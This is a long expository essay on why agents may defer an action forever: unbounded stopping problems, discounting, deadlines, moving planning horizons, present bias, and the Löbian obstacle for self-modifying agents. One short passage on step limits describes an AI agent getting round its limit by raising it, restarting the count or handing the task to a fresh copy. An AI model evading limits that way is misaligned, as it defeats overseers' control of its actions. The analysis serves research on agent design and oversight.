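But as the owner becomes more patient, the best plan in the table is to wait longer, eventually past any step we pick. The limit of these plans is never drinking, which is the worst plan of all. So it is a mistake for a designer to treat perfect patience as a harmless simplification of a factor such as 0.999999. An owner with that factor gets wine worth 0.999, while a perfectly patient owner has no best plan and gets nothing if she follows the limit of the other plans.

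Discounting also misdescribes the owner's preferences. She doesn't care when she drinks, yet choosing a factor of 0.999 over 0.99 amounts to choosing step 31 over step 9. This is less of an objection for the designer of an artificial agent because, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, a discount function gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is. But discounting discourages delay only if the agent wants to perform the act, because it makes an unwelcome act look better the later it comes.

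### When the payoff grows too fast

The wine improves by less and less, so any fixed discount eventually outweighs the improvement. Casper describes a case in which this never happens. An agent has a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. It can tap the whole reservoir or keep it for another step. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reservoir that has doubled still counts for 1.98 times as much as before, so the agent keeps maintaining it and never taps it.

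When growth is steady, a small change in the discount factor can also reverse the decision. The foundation that earns 5 percent a year above inflation can treat 1.05 times as many patients if it waits a year. If its trustees discount by 0.96 a year, the later treatments count for 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times as much as the present ones, so the trustees should always wait. If they discount by 0.95, the later treatments count for only 0.9975 times as much, so they should spend everything today. No fixed factor makes year 15 the uniquely best date, because the comparison comes out the same way every year. The wine's owner gets a sensible date in between because her gains from waiting shrink over time.

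The notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* state that a plan in a discounted problem is equalizing only if the expected attainable value, discounted back to the start, goes to zero as the number of steps grows. A limit on total value guarantees that every plan meets this condition. The growing reservoir violates it because its value rises faster than the discount reduces it. Casper warns that this can affect agents trained by temporal-difference learning, a common family of methods in which an agent learns the value of a situation from its estimate of the next one. If expected reward grows faster than the discount reduces it, the learned values never settle.

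### A constant risk of losing the chance

An owner who does not discount may still have a reason to hurry, because the bottle could break. If it has a 1 percent chance of breaking before each new step, she still has it at step 9 with probability 0.99⁸, and the expected value of drinking then is 0.99⁸ × 0.9. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the same formula, so the best time to drink is again step 9 or 10. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, she should drink at step 31, and she has about a 3 percent chance of losing the bottle before then.

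Chatterjee and colleagues show that, in general, maximising a discounted reward is the same as maximising an undiscounted one in a process that has the same chance of ending at every step. Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar justification for discounting, in which the agent may die at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

The owner can take account of a risk without changing what she values, because the risk is a fact about her situation. But she needs to know that it won't shrink too quickly. Waiting at step n is worthwhile whenever the risk of losing the bottle before the next step is below 1/(n+1)². Suppose the risk is 1/(n+1)³, which is 1 in 8 at step 1 and 1 in 27 at step 2. Waiting is then always worthwhile. The bottle survives forever with a probability of about 0.81, so the values of later and later plans rise toward 0.81, while never drinking is still worth 0. The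 owner therefore faces the original problem with a lower upper limit, even though the risk never disappears.

Even a large, constant risk does not stop an agent if the potential gains are large enough. In one of Casper's games, a player starts with $2 and may quit or flip a coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by more than 2. Tails on turn k wipes them out, costs the player a further k dollars and ends the game. Suppose heads triples the winnings. The first flip gives an even chance of having $6 or losing $1, an average of $2.50, compared with $2 for quitting. After one head, the next flip gives an even chance of having $18 or losing $2, an average of $8, compared with $6 for quitting. Flipping again has a higher average than quitting at every later turn too. But a player who never quits is certain to see tails eventually, and loses $2 on average. A ceiling on utility would eventually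 make quitting the better choice, since near the ceiling, triple her current winnings would be worth hardly more to her than what she already has.

Because a discount acts like a risk, it can also distort an agent's choices when no such risk exists. Suppose an agent can reach its target for certain in 100 steps, or take a gamble that reaches it in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses it forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the safe route at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the gamble at 0.495, so it gambles. Chatterjee and colleagues note that discounting favours runs that reach the target early but does not account for how long failed runs last. Adding a discount only to stop an agent from delaying may therefore make it take unnecessary chances.

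### A price on each step

A designer can also penalize the agent for waiting. If each step subtracts 0.001 from the wine owner's payoff, she should wait while the wine's next improvement, 1/((n+1)(n+2)), is larger than that. The improvement is 1/992 at step 30 and 1/1056 at step 31, so she drinks at step 31. A penalty and a discount have nearly the same effect here because the wine is worth almost 1 by then. But the penalty makes the payoff from waiting forever infinitely negative, rather than zero, and it gives her a best plan because waiting eventually stops raising her payoff. It does not help with Casper's reservoir, which already has a fixed penalty that the doubling soon far exceeds.

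Chatterjee and colleagues consider several rewards of this kind for a system that has to reach a target. One gives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every step taken on the way. If the bonus is too small, the system does best to end the run quickly by any route, including through the danger zone.

A designer can also easily give a system a reason to delay. Suppose the system gets 1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering the danger zone and 0 for each step in between. It then maximises its chance of reaching the target. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the system gets 2 for reaching the target and 1 for each step in between, so it does best to stay in between for as long as it can. This happens because the system controls how long the run lasts. If the length were fixed, every plan would gain the same total and the best plan would not change.

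### Deadlines

An owner whose last chance to drink is at step T drinks then and gets T/(T+1), which is 1/(T+1) less than the original upper limit of 1. This is now the most she can get, so her plan is both thrifty and equalizing. The deadline also makes the one-step test reliable again. It does not require her to be impatient, and it works even for the reservoir, which the agent would tap at the last step.

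Lattimore and Hutter treat a fixed lifetime as a form of discounting that counts payoffs in full until the end and ignores them afterward. This produces consistent plans, but they object that someone has to know the lifetime in advance. The wine example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose the owner knows only that her last chance to drink the wine will come at some step from 1 to 1,000, with each step equally likely and no warning. Her best plan is to drink at step 31, when she has a 97 percent chance of still being able to, and the plan's expected value is about 0.94. If she had known the deadline was step 1,000, she would have waited until then and got more than 0.999.

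It also matters who sets the deadline. If nature or another person sets it, the owner only has to respond to it, but if she sets it herself, she has to choose a value of T, and every value is worse than the next larger one. This is the wine problem reduced to a single choice. Choosing once helps in one way, because she can pick a large T and stop deliberating, whereas an owner who chooses again at every step may defer forever.

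The deadline settles when she drinks only if she can't extend it. At step T, waiting one more step would add 1/((T+1)(T+2)) to her payoff. If extensions carry no penalty and are always available, she takes one every time, and the deadline has no effect on what she does. If each extension lowers her payoff by 0.001, she keeps extending until step 31. If requests succeed 99 percent of the time and she must let step T pass before learning the result, she should stop asking at step 9 or 10, as she would with a 1 percent risk of breakage. In the last two cases she still drinks, but the penalty or risk of extending determines when.

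The same applies to an AI agent with a step limit. The limit guarantees an end to the work only if the agent can't raise it, restart the count or hand the task to a new copy with its own limit. If the agent can ask an overseer for more steps, the limit also works only if the overseer is willing to refuse. An overseer who reasons as the wine's owner does will find each request reasonable and grant them all.

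### Good-enough rules

A good-enough rule accepts any option that meets a set threshold. If the owner of the wine sets hers at 0.99, she can drink at step 99. She can make the loss as small as she likes by raising the threshold, and she will reach any threshold below 1 at some definite step. Her choice of 0.99 over 0.999 is somewhat arbitrary, but a higher threshold could gain her at most 0.01.

To work as a stopping rule, however, the rule has to require the owner to take the first acceptable drink, not merely permit it. At step 99, drinking now is good enough, but so is the plan to drink at step 100. If she may adopt any acceptable plan, she could switch to the later one, and at step 100 she could switch again. She could have an acceptable plan at every step and never drink.

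When the reward has no upper limit, any threshold leaves an unlimited amount unclaimed. The woman with St Peter's notebook might decide that a million days in heaven is enough. At one second per mark, she could earn another million by spending less than twelve more days in hell. If that was a good trade for the first million, she needs a reason to refuse it for the second. The threshold is still very valuable because it keeps her from marking the notebook forever, but it gives her no reason to stop at a million rather than at some other number.

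Rubio argues that a threshold rule can fail even when the amount available has an upper limit. Suppose someone hands you a blank cheque on an account with unlimited funds, and your rule is to accept anything over $77. You can satisfy the rule by writing any larger amount. Now suppose the account holds exactly $77, you can write amounts in any fraction of a cent, and the bank voids any cheque that empties the account. Every valid amount is below your threshold. The usual fallback is to take the best available option, but there is none, because you could always have written a slightly larger amount. Rubio concludes that the rule gives no guidance in the kind of case it was meant for. The same problem arises for any other threshold when the account holds exactly that amount.

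The obvious fix is to measure the threshold from the upper limit, for instance by accepting anything within a cent of it. This works for the $77 account and the wine, but not for the woman with the notebook, because her case has no upper limit.

The threshold also has to apply to what the wine's owner makes of this particular opportunity. Rubio considers a rule that allows any act as long as the world as a whole remains good enough. In a vast multiverse full of splendid universes, this rule would let someone kill everyone within reach, because the total would still be above the threshold. A threshold for the owner's whole life has a milder form of this problem. If her life is already good enough without the wine, it permits her never to drink it.

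### Rubio's three norms

Rubio's ban on worst options, which ruled out marking the notebook forever, applies whenever there is more than one option. Rubio combines it with two other norms that seem just as harmless. The first is that an option is forbidden if a forbidden option dominates it. The second is that removing options does not change the verdict on those that remain, so an allowed option stays allowed in a smaller menu. Rubio's example of the second is that if LeBron James is one of the best basketball players in the world, he is also one of the best in the United States.

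Together they forbid everything the owner of the wine could do. Removing every plan worse than drinking at step 99 leaves a smaller menu of drinking at step 99 or later. Drinking at step 99 is the worst option in that menu, so it is forbidden. If it had been allowed in the full menu, it would have stayed allowed in the smaller one, so it is forbidden in the full menu too. The same argument works for every other step. Never drinking is also forbidden, because it is the worst option in the full menu.

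Unlike this proof, another version by Rubio uses the norm that any option dominated by a forbidden option is also forbidden. It concerns a God who has to choose a world to create when there is no best one. If any world is forbidden, so is every worse one. This God cannot do what is forbidden, so those worlds are no longer options. The least good of the remaining worlds is then the worst option, so it is forbidden too, and repeating the step eliminates every world. Rubio avoids this conclusion by denying that any norms govern God's choice. That version does not apply to the wine's owner, because she is able to do forbidden things. The proof about step 99 does apply to her, and she can't claim that she is exempt from norms as God is.

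Any rule that lets her do something must therefore break either the ban on worst options or the norm about removing options. A plain threshold of 0.99 breaks the ban on worst options, because in a menu of only steps 99 and 100 it allows both, although step 99 is worse. Accepting anything within a fixed distance of the upper limit breaks the ban for the same reason, but it satisfies the other two norms. Rubio dismisses thresholds that depend on the menu partly because they conflict with the norm about removing options. Some do, such as "accept anything better than half the options", under which an option can become unacceptable when worse ones are removed. But a fixed distance from the upper limit satisfies the norm, because removing options can only lower the limit, so any remaining option that was close enough still is.

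A more moderate rule requires the best option when there is one and allows an option that is good enough only when there isn't. It correctly selects step 100 from the menu of steps 99 and 100. But it allows step 99 in the full menu and forbids it in the two-step menu, so it breaks the norm about removing options. It also still allows step 99 in the endless menu that starts at step 99, where that step is the worst option.

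Rubio defends the ban on worst options by asking what could count in favour of one, since it has less intrinsic goodness than any alternative and isn't better than any other option. This is persuasive when the worst option is bad or when a best one is available. It is less persuasive when the worst option is to drink at step 1,000,000, which comes within a millionth of the upper limit, and every alternative can also be faulted because a later step would have been better.

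In practice, the owner may not have to give up the ban. At step 99, she can drink now, drink later or never drink. Never drinking is the worst of these, so the ban does not stop her from drinking now. It would stop her only if she could not wait forever, and the possibility of waiting forever is what made her choice dangerous in the first place.

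## Horizons that move with the agent

The owner of the EverBetter Wine has no best plan, but an agent that has one can still put it off forever if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, because its horizon moves forward with each step it takes.

Suppose an agent can stay at home and collect a reward of 1 at every step. It can also take a four-step round trip, with rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 0, and it can't turn back halfway. Over 100 steps, staying at home yields a total of 100. The best plan yields 251, from 25 trips and one step at home. The last trip reaches the reward of 10 at step 100, so the agent doesn't need to return.

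Now suppose the agent always chooses the plan with the highest total reward over the next four steps. Setting out at once yields 0 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 10. Staying one step and then setting out yields 1 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 11, because the return trip, which yields nothing, falls outside the four-step window. So the agent stays, planning to leave at the next step. By then the window has also moved forward one step, so the comparison gives the same result. The agent keeps postponing its departure in this way and never leaves.

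| Steps the agent counts | Total if it sets out now | Best total if it waits first | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Sets out |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | Never leaves |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | Never leaves |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | Never leaves |
| 7 | 20 | 14 | Sets out |

Looking further ahead can therefore make the agent do worse. With a three-step window, it leaves at once because any delay would push the prize out of view. With a four-step window, it can see the prize even if it waits.

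Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives an example with almost the same payoffs as the wine. An agent receives nothing until it first performs a certain act, and if it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. Suppose it counts only rewards from the current step and the next. Acting now gives (k−1)/k, waiting once and then acting gives k/(k+1), and waiting twice gives 0. The agent always prefers to wait once and then act, so it never receives a reward. An agent with an unlimited horizon would also wait forever, but only because no step is the best one to act at. The two-step agent always has a best plan, which is to act at the next step, but it abandons that plan when the next step arrives.

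Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to show the worst case for an agent with a moving window. They add that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and that this rarely seems to hurt their play, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

### Time consistency

An agent is time consistent if the plan it now ranks best for any later situation is still the one it ranks best when that situation arises. An agent that responds to new information can be time consistent, because a full plan specifies what to do after each possible observation.

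Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different set of weights at each step. Write dₜᵏ for the weight that it gives at step k to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

dₜᵏ = αₖ · dₜ¹ for every t ≥ k.

The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future dates must stay the same.

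Experiments on people provide an example of a changing ratio. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. At first, they give day 31 more than 100/110, or about 91 percent, of the weight they give day 30, but by day 30 they give it less. Whenever the ratio between the weights of two days changes over time, there is a pair of rewards like this whose order reverses.

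A sliding window changes these ratios as the agent moves. At step 1, the four-step agent gives full weight to step 4 and none to step 5, but at step 2 it gives them equal weight. A fixed lifetime ends at the same step however old the agent is, so it leaves the ratios unchanged. For this reason, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agents a fixed lifetime in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

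The theorem shows that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent scheme among those that depend only on how far away a reward is. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward's value by a fixed factor for each step of delay, as in the wine example. Robert Strotz reached the corresponding result in 1955.

A consistent agent can still fail to act. The wine's owner gives every date a weight of 1, so she is consistent, but she never drinks the wine. Lattimore and Hutter exclude cases like hers by assuming that the value still to come shrinks toward zero as time passes.

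They also show that small inconsistencies do limited harm. Roughly, the agent's loss is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors therefore do little harm, as does cutting off a geometric discount far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cut-off at 50 steps, a reward enters the window with a weight of about 0.005, whereas in the travel example it enters at full weight.

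An agent that knows it is inconsistent can try to predict its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player and look for a set of choices that no player would want to depart from. In their version of the two-step example, acting at step 1 gives a reward of 1/2 and acting at step 2 gives 2/3. Exactly two sets of choices qualify, acting at every odd step and acting at every even step. A player does better to wait if the next player will act. Otherwise it does better to act now, because any later reward falls outside its window. The first player prefers the even pattern, so the agent waits once and receives 2/3. This approach requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change, and it requires all the players to settle on the same pattern. Lattimore and Hutter count the second requirement as a reason to use consistent discounting instead.

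### Hutter's choices of horizon

AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model and discusses several ways to set it.

Designers can rarely set a fixed lifetime correctly, because people decide how long to run an agent partly by how good its output is.

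Geometric discounting removes the need for an end date but introduces its own time scale. With a discount factor of 0.95, half the total weight falls within the next 14 steps. For any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter notes that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds can also settle permanently on a worse machine, because it gives too little weight to the later gains from testing the others.

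An agent with a growing horizon looks further ahead as it ages. If it weights a reward at step t by 1/t², for example, the distance it looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k rarely plan for more than the next k years. The scheme is time consistent because a reward's weight depends on its date and not on the agent's age when it plans. However, the agent is short-sighted early on. Under these weights, the wine's owner would drink at step 1 and get only 0.5. If she received the same bottle at step 1,000 of her life, she would keep it until the bottle's 22nd step and get about 0.96.

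Hutter was uneasy about limiting foresight even in this way. He preferred to weight each date by 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the date. These weights give a horizon that grows faster than any computable function, but nobody can compute them exactly.

An infinite horizon avoids choosing a time scale, but Hutter warns that "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and it receives reward only on holiday. An agent that lives 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100, while one that lives 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows, the holiday starts later without limit, so the immortal agent works forever and receives no reward. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would have given it reward on two thirds of all days. Maximising the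 long-run average reward does not make the agent start resting either, because any finite delay leaves that average unchanged.

Hutter was unsure whether the choice would matter much if the lifetime were enormous, such as 2 to the power 65,536 steps, or would turn out to be a central problem for planning in AI.

### A simulation from 2017

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests these ideas on a simulated agent. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move toward a reward of 1,000, which took six consecutive moves to reach. The agent knew exactly how its world worked, so ignorance could not explain its choices. It planned by tree search, which estimates the value of plans by sampling possible continuations. Each run lasted 200 steps.

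Lamont and colleagues first tried geometric discount factors from 0.1 to 1. At 0.4 or below, the agent always took the reward of 4 and earned 792 in total. At 0.6 or above, it kept making the journey and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it switched between the two. In these runs, they never detected the agent departing from the plan it had just made.

They then tried hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward by 1/(1 + κ × delay) and which economists often use to model human impatience. When κ was below 1.8, the agent made the journey. When κ was above 1.8, it took the 4 and planned to keep taking it. At 1.8, it planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then set out, but it never set out. It therefore broke its previous plan at all 200 steps and earned 792, the same as an agent that never planned to leave.

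The value of 1.8 does not follow from the formula. With κ = 1.8, the prize is worth 1,000/10 = 100 if the agent sets out at once and about 85 if it sets out one step later. Waiting would therefore gain 4 but lose about 15, so an exact planner would have set out at once. The approximate search may have caused the delay at that setting, though hyperbolic discounting can produce the same pattern in an exact planner when the rewards are closer in size.

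Under a growing horizon, with weights of 1/t^1.01, the agent took the reward of 4 for about the first 100 steps, then made occasional journeys, and finally made only journeys. It earned 15,412, a little under half of the best total. Lamont and colleagues detected no inconsistency here either, so this agent lost rewards because it was short-sighted early on, but it did not delay forever.

### Planning horizons in current agents

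Agents built on large language models rarely have such an explicit horizon. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training these models with reinforcement learning set the discount factor to 1 over finite runs. In the terms above, this is a fixed lifetime without discounting. It is time consistent, but it gives the model no reason to finish early unless the task supplies one.

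Some developers do use a lower discount factor. *GEM* (2025), which presents a set of training environments, describes training a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from "higher" and "lower" hints. Lower factors pushed the model toward the most efficient strategy, which needs about 5.6 guesses. But *ProCredit* (2026) points out that with a factor of 0.95, each added turn reduces the credit earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5 percent, whether or not the added turn was useful. On its medium and hard tasks, removing turns lowered the success rate.

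Training rewards do not determine how far ahead a model plans. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal states while it reasoned. In one task, the model counted through a list of digits to decide whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a short planning horizon. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the tasks, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

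In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents that choose each action by how good it looks locally often make early mistakes they can't recover from. They instead had agents simulate possible futures, take only the first action of the best one, and then plan again. This improved results on their benchmarks, mostly with small models. But because the agent replans after each action, its horizon moves with it. Their question-answering tasks don't reward waiting, but in the travel example, an agent that planned this way and looked four steps ahead would never leave home.

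How often the agent replans therefore matters, as well as how far ahead it looks. If the four-step traveller carried out its first plan before making another, it would set out at step 2. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares the two approaches in tasks where agents call tools to retrieve data. Agents that planned the whole task in advance and revised it only when necessary were about as accurate as those that planned one step at a time, and they used far fewer tokens. According to the paper, planning step by step may still be better when the agent must explore or faces a lot of uncertainty.

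Evidence on how language models discount is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or various sums 1 to 60 months later, and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. The fit improved with model size. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested. Both studies asked about hypothetical money, and an agent's answers may not match how it schedules its own work.

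A direct test would have to give an agent repeated chances to act. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close with a 20-step task in which the agent can stop at any step for a reward of 1, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. Waiting is the right choice, so the task can detect an agent that stops too early. A test for procrastination would have to give the larger reward to an agent that acts instead of waiting.

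### People who expect to be more patient tomorrow

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied people who put too much weight on the present and don't expect to do so tomorrow. Suppose a woman has to file a form, which takes 10 units of effort, and each day's delay is as bad for her as 1 unit of effort. She counts everything after today at half its value. Filing today counts as 10, while filing tomorrow counts as 1 + 10/2 = 6, so she waits. She expects to compare 10 with 11 tomorrow and file the form then. But when tomorrow comes, she halves the later burdens again and keeps waiting. After 100 days, the delay has been as bad for her as 100 units of effort, when filing on the first day would have taken 10. *Inconsistent Planning* (2021) notes that the ratio between such a person's total burden and the lowest possible burden has no upper limit.

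*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) distinguishes naive people, who think they have no present bias, from sophisticated people, who know the exact size of theirs. If the woman were sophisticated, she would wait at most nine days, because a ten-day wait would seem to cost her 1 + (9 + 10)/2 = 10.5, more than filing today.

The four-step traveller is naive in the same way, since it assumes that it will follow today's plan tomorrow. But it values every step in its window equally and goes wrong by ignoring what lies just beyond, whereas the woman goes wrong by overvaluing today.

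The woman may also put off learning about her pattern of delay, as Christensen and Murooka (2019) show in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*. In their model, a person can find out how patient she will be in future, but doing so takes one period in which she can't also work on the task. Under some kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic, she may postpone this forever even if finding out is otherwise free. The result assumes that she can't commit herself to later actions, and that she draws conclusions from her own delays only if she decides to. An AI agent with a log of its broken plans could avoid the second limitation if its planner used the log.

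Some remedies for deferral in people also work on the traveller. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) models a task as a network of possible steps, and *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) describes how removing some steps can get a biased agent to its goal. If the office accepts forms only every tenth day, the woman files hers the first time it opens, because waiting for the next opening would seem to cost 10.5. If the traveller can leave only at every tenth step, it leaves each time, because staying would yield 4 over its window and the trip yields 10. It then earns 16 every ten steps, compared with 10 when it could leave at any step.

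A deadline helps less. If the traveller knows its run ends at step 100, it waits until step 98, the last step from which it can still reach the prize, and earns 107 instead of the available 251. Binding works for both the traveller and the woman if it fixes the departure before the next chance to reconsider. The traveller's designer can also replace the sliding window with weights that stay attached to fixed dates, which nobody can do for the woman.

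## Trusting a later self to do it

The four-step traveller never leaves home because its later versions consider different windows of time and break its plans. An agent whose values and horizon never change can also put off an act forever if it relies on its later self to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox in a 2013 technical report. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with an example involving a button.

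An agent wants someone to press a button at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button itself or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It is willing to do nothing whenever it can show that someone will still press the button later.

1. Suppose the agent does nothing now. At the next step, its next version will either press the button or do nothing.
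2. If the next version presses, the agent has what it wanted.
3. If the next version does nothing, it must have found a good argument that a press will come later anyway.
4. The next version reasons as well as the agent does, so the conclusion of that argument is true.
5. A press will therefore come either way, and the agent can do nothing now.

The next version is in the same position and reaches the same conclusion, as does every version after it, so the press never comes.

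Unlike the owner of the wine, this agent gains nothing by waiting. A press is worth 1 whether it happens at step 1 or step 1,000, and never pressing is worth 0, so any plan that includes a press is optimal. The payoff drops if the agent waits forever, but the agent has no incentive to keep waiting, just as Eve would have no incentive to keep taking pieces if she didn't care about apple. The one-step deviation test would catch the mistake of never pressing, because a press at any single step would raise the payoff from 0 to 1. The agent misses this because it wrongly expects a later version of itself to press, so it thinks it is choosing between pressing now and pressing later.

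The argument's fourth step is the faulty one. The version at step 2 can make its argument only because it trusts the version at step 3, which can make its own only because it trusts the version at step 4, and so on. No version has independent grounds for the guarantee it relies on. If there were a last step, the version there would have no later version to trust, so it would press, and that would make all the earlier arguments correct. An endless series has no last step, so the trust has no basis, like a proof by induction without a base case. Yet the argument's fourth step is hard to give up, because an agent that rejects it has to distrust a reasoner exactly as good as itself.

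### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Two theorems of mathematical logic describe what follows when a formal system proves statements about its own reliability. A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove a false statement as long as it doesn't also prove the negation.

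According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains some basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves every statement.

Löb's theorem extends this to individual claims. Roughly, if a theory proves that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then the theory proves P (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove P. It can therefore prove its own consistency, because the new assumption could cause a contradiction only if T proved P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves P.

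A theory can therefore prove that a claim is true if provable in the theory only when it also proves the claim itself. Let P be "some version of the agent will press the button at some step". If the agent's theory proves "if P is provable in this theory, then P is true", it also proves P, without any information about which version will press.

### Too much trust or too little

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a fallback action and a suggester, a program that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester proposes another action, with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. In the button problem, the fallback is to press the button, and the suggestion is to do nothing and leave an identical agent in charge.

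To justify this suggestion, the suggester has to prove that the next version will do at least as well as its own fallback. This looks obvious from outside, because the next version departs from the fallback only when it has a valid proof that another action is as good. But the argument assumes that whatever the next version can prove is true, so the suggester's own theory must include that principle.

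If both versions use the same theory and it includes this principle, the theory proves that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is a proof of its own consistency, so the theory is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that the next version's fallback is the worst possible policy. The agent can therefore use the theory to justify any choice, including leaving the button alone forever.

Suppose instead that both versions use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC doesn't include the principle, so the suggester has no proof and the agent presses the button. But the agent also rejects harmless rewrites, such as one that keeps its design and runs faster. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares call it "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". They warn that any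 way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, has a stranger version of this problem. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't rule out that continuing will lead it to a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

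Several proposals avoid the obstacle by limiting what an agent knows or what its successor may do. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a result by Timothy Carlson confirming a conjecture by William Reinhardt. A truthful machine can't know both that it is truthful and exactly what its code is, but it can know that it is truthful and has some code. This is of limited use for rewriting, because an agent that approves a successor has to know which program it is approving. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that do not always know whether they know something, which removes one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a successor that can prove theorems but can't act. The first agent can then judge each result separately, without endorsing all its successor's decisions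 in advance. It also has no reason to leave pressing the button to a successor that can't press it.

### A different theory for each version

Successive versions could also use different theories, each proving only the next one sound, so that no theory has to prove its own soundness. A theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that this can't work in full, because there is no computable endless sequence of sound theories, each containing basic arithmetic, in which every theory proves the next one sound.

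Suppose version n of the agent reasons with a theory Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later version will. Tₙ can prove that either version n+1 will press or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later version will. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, Tₙ proves that some version after n will press. This holds for every n, so no version ever presses, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

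But the theories in such a chain need not contradict themselves. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found an endless chain of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one sound, although none is sound. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) reconstruct a similar chain by the logician Albert Visser in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. Consistency is therefore a poor safeguard against procrastination. An agent with such a theory could keep proving that the button will be pressed without ever reaching a contradiction, because at any step the press might still be ahead.

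One way to keep the theories sound is to have each successor use a weaker theory than its predecessor, which limits the number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as T₀. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent has reached T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

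This countdown also solves the button problem. The versions with T₇ down to T₁ may each do nothing, because they can trust the next version. The version with T₀ has no proof that a later version will press the button, so it presses the button itself, and all the earlier versions were right to expect a press.

Fallenstein and Soares find the countdown unsatisfactory, but it could start from a much larger number. Mathematicians usually prove ZFC consistent by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists, and the same assumption proves every Tₙ consistent. An agent that started a million theories up and rewrote itself every hour would not run out of theories for 114 years. Still, someone has to choose the starting number, and the agent moves to a weaker theory with every rewrite.

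### Open-ended and dated requirements

Fallenstein's own chain does not run out. It gives up some trust instead. Each theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and one further axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can check the first half by calculation. So if ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

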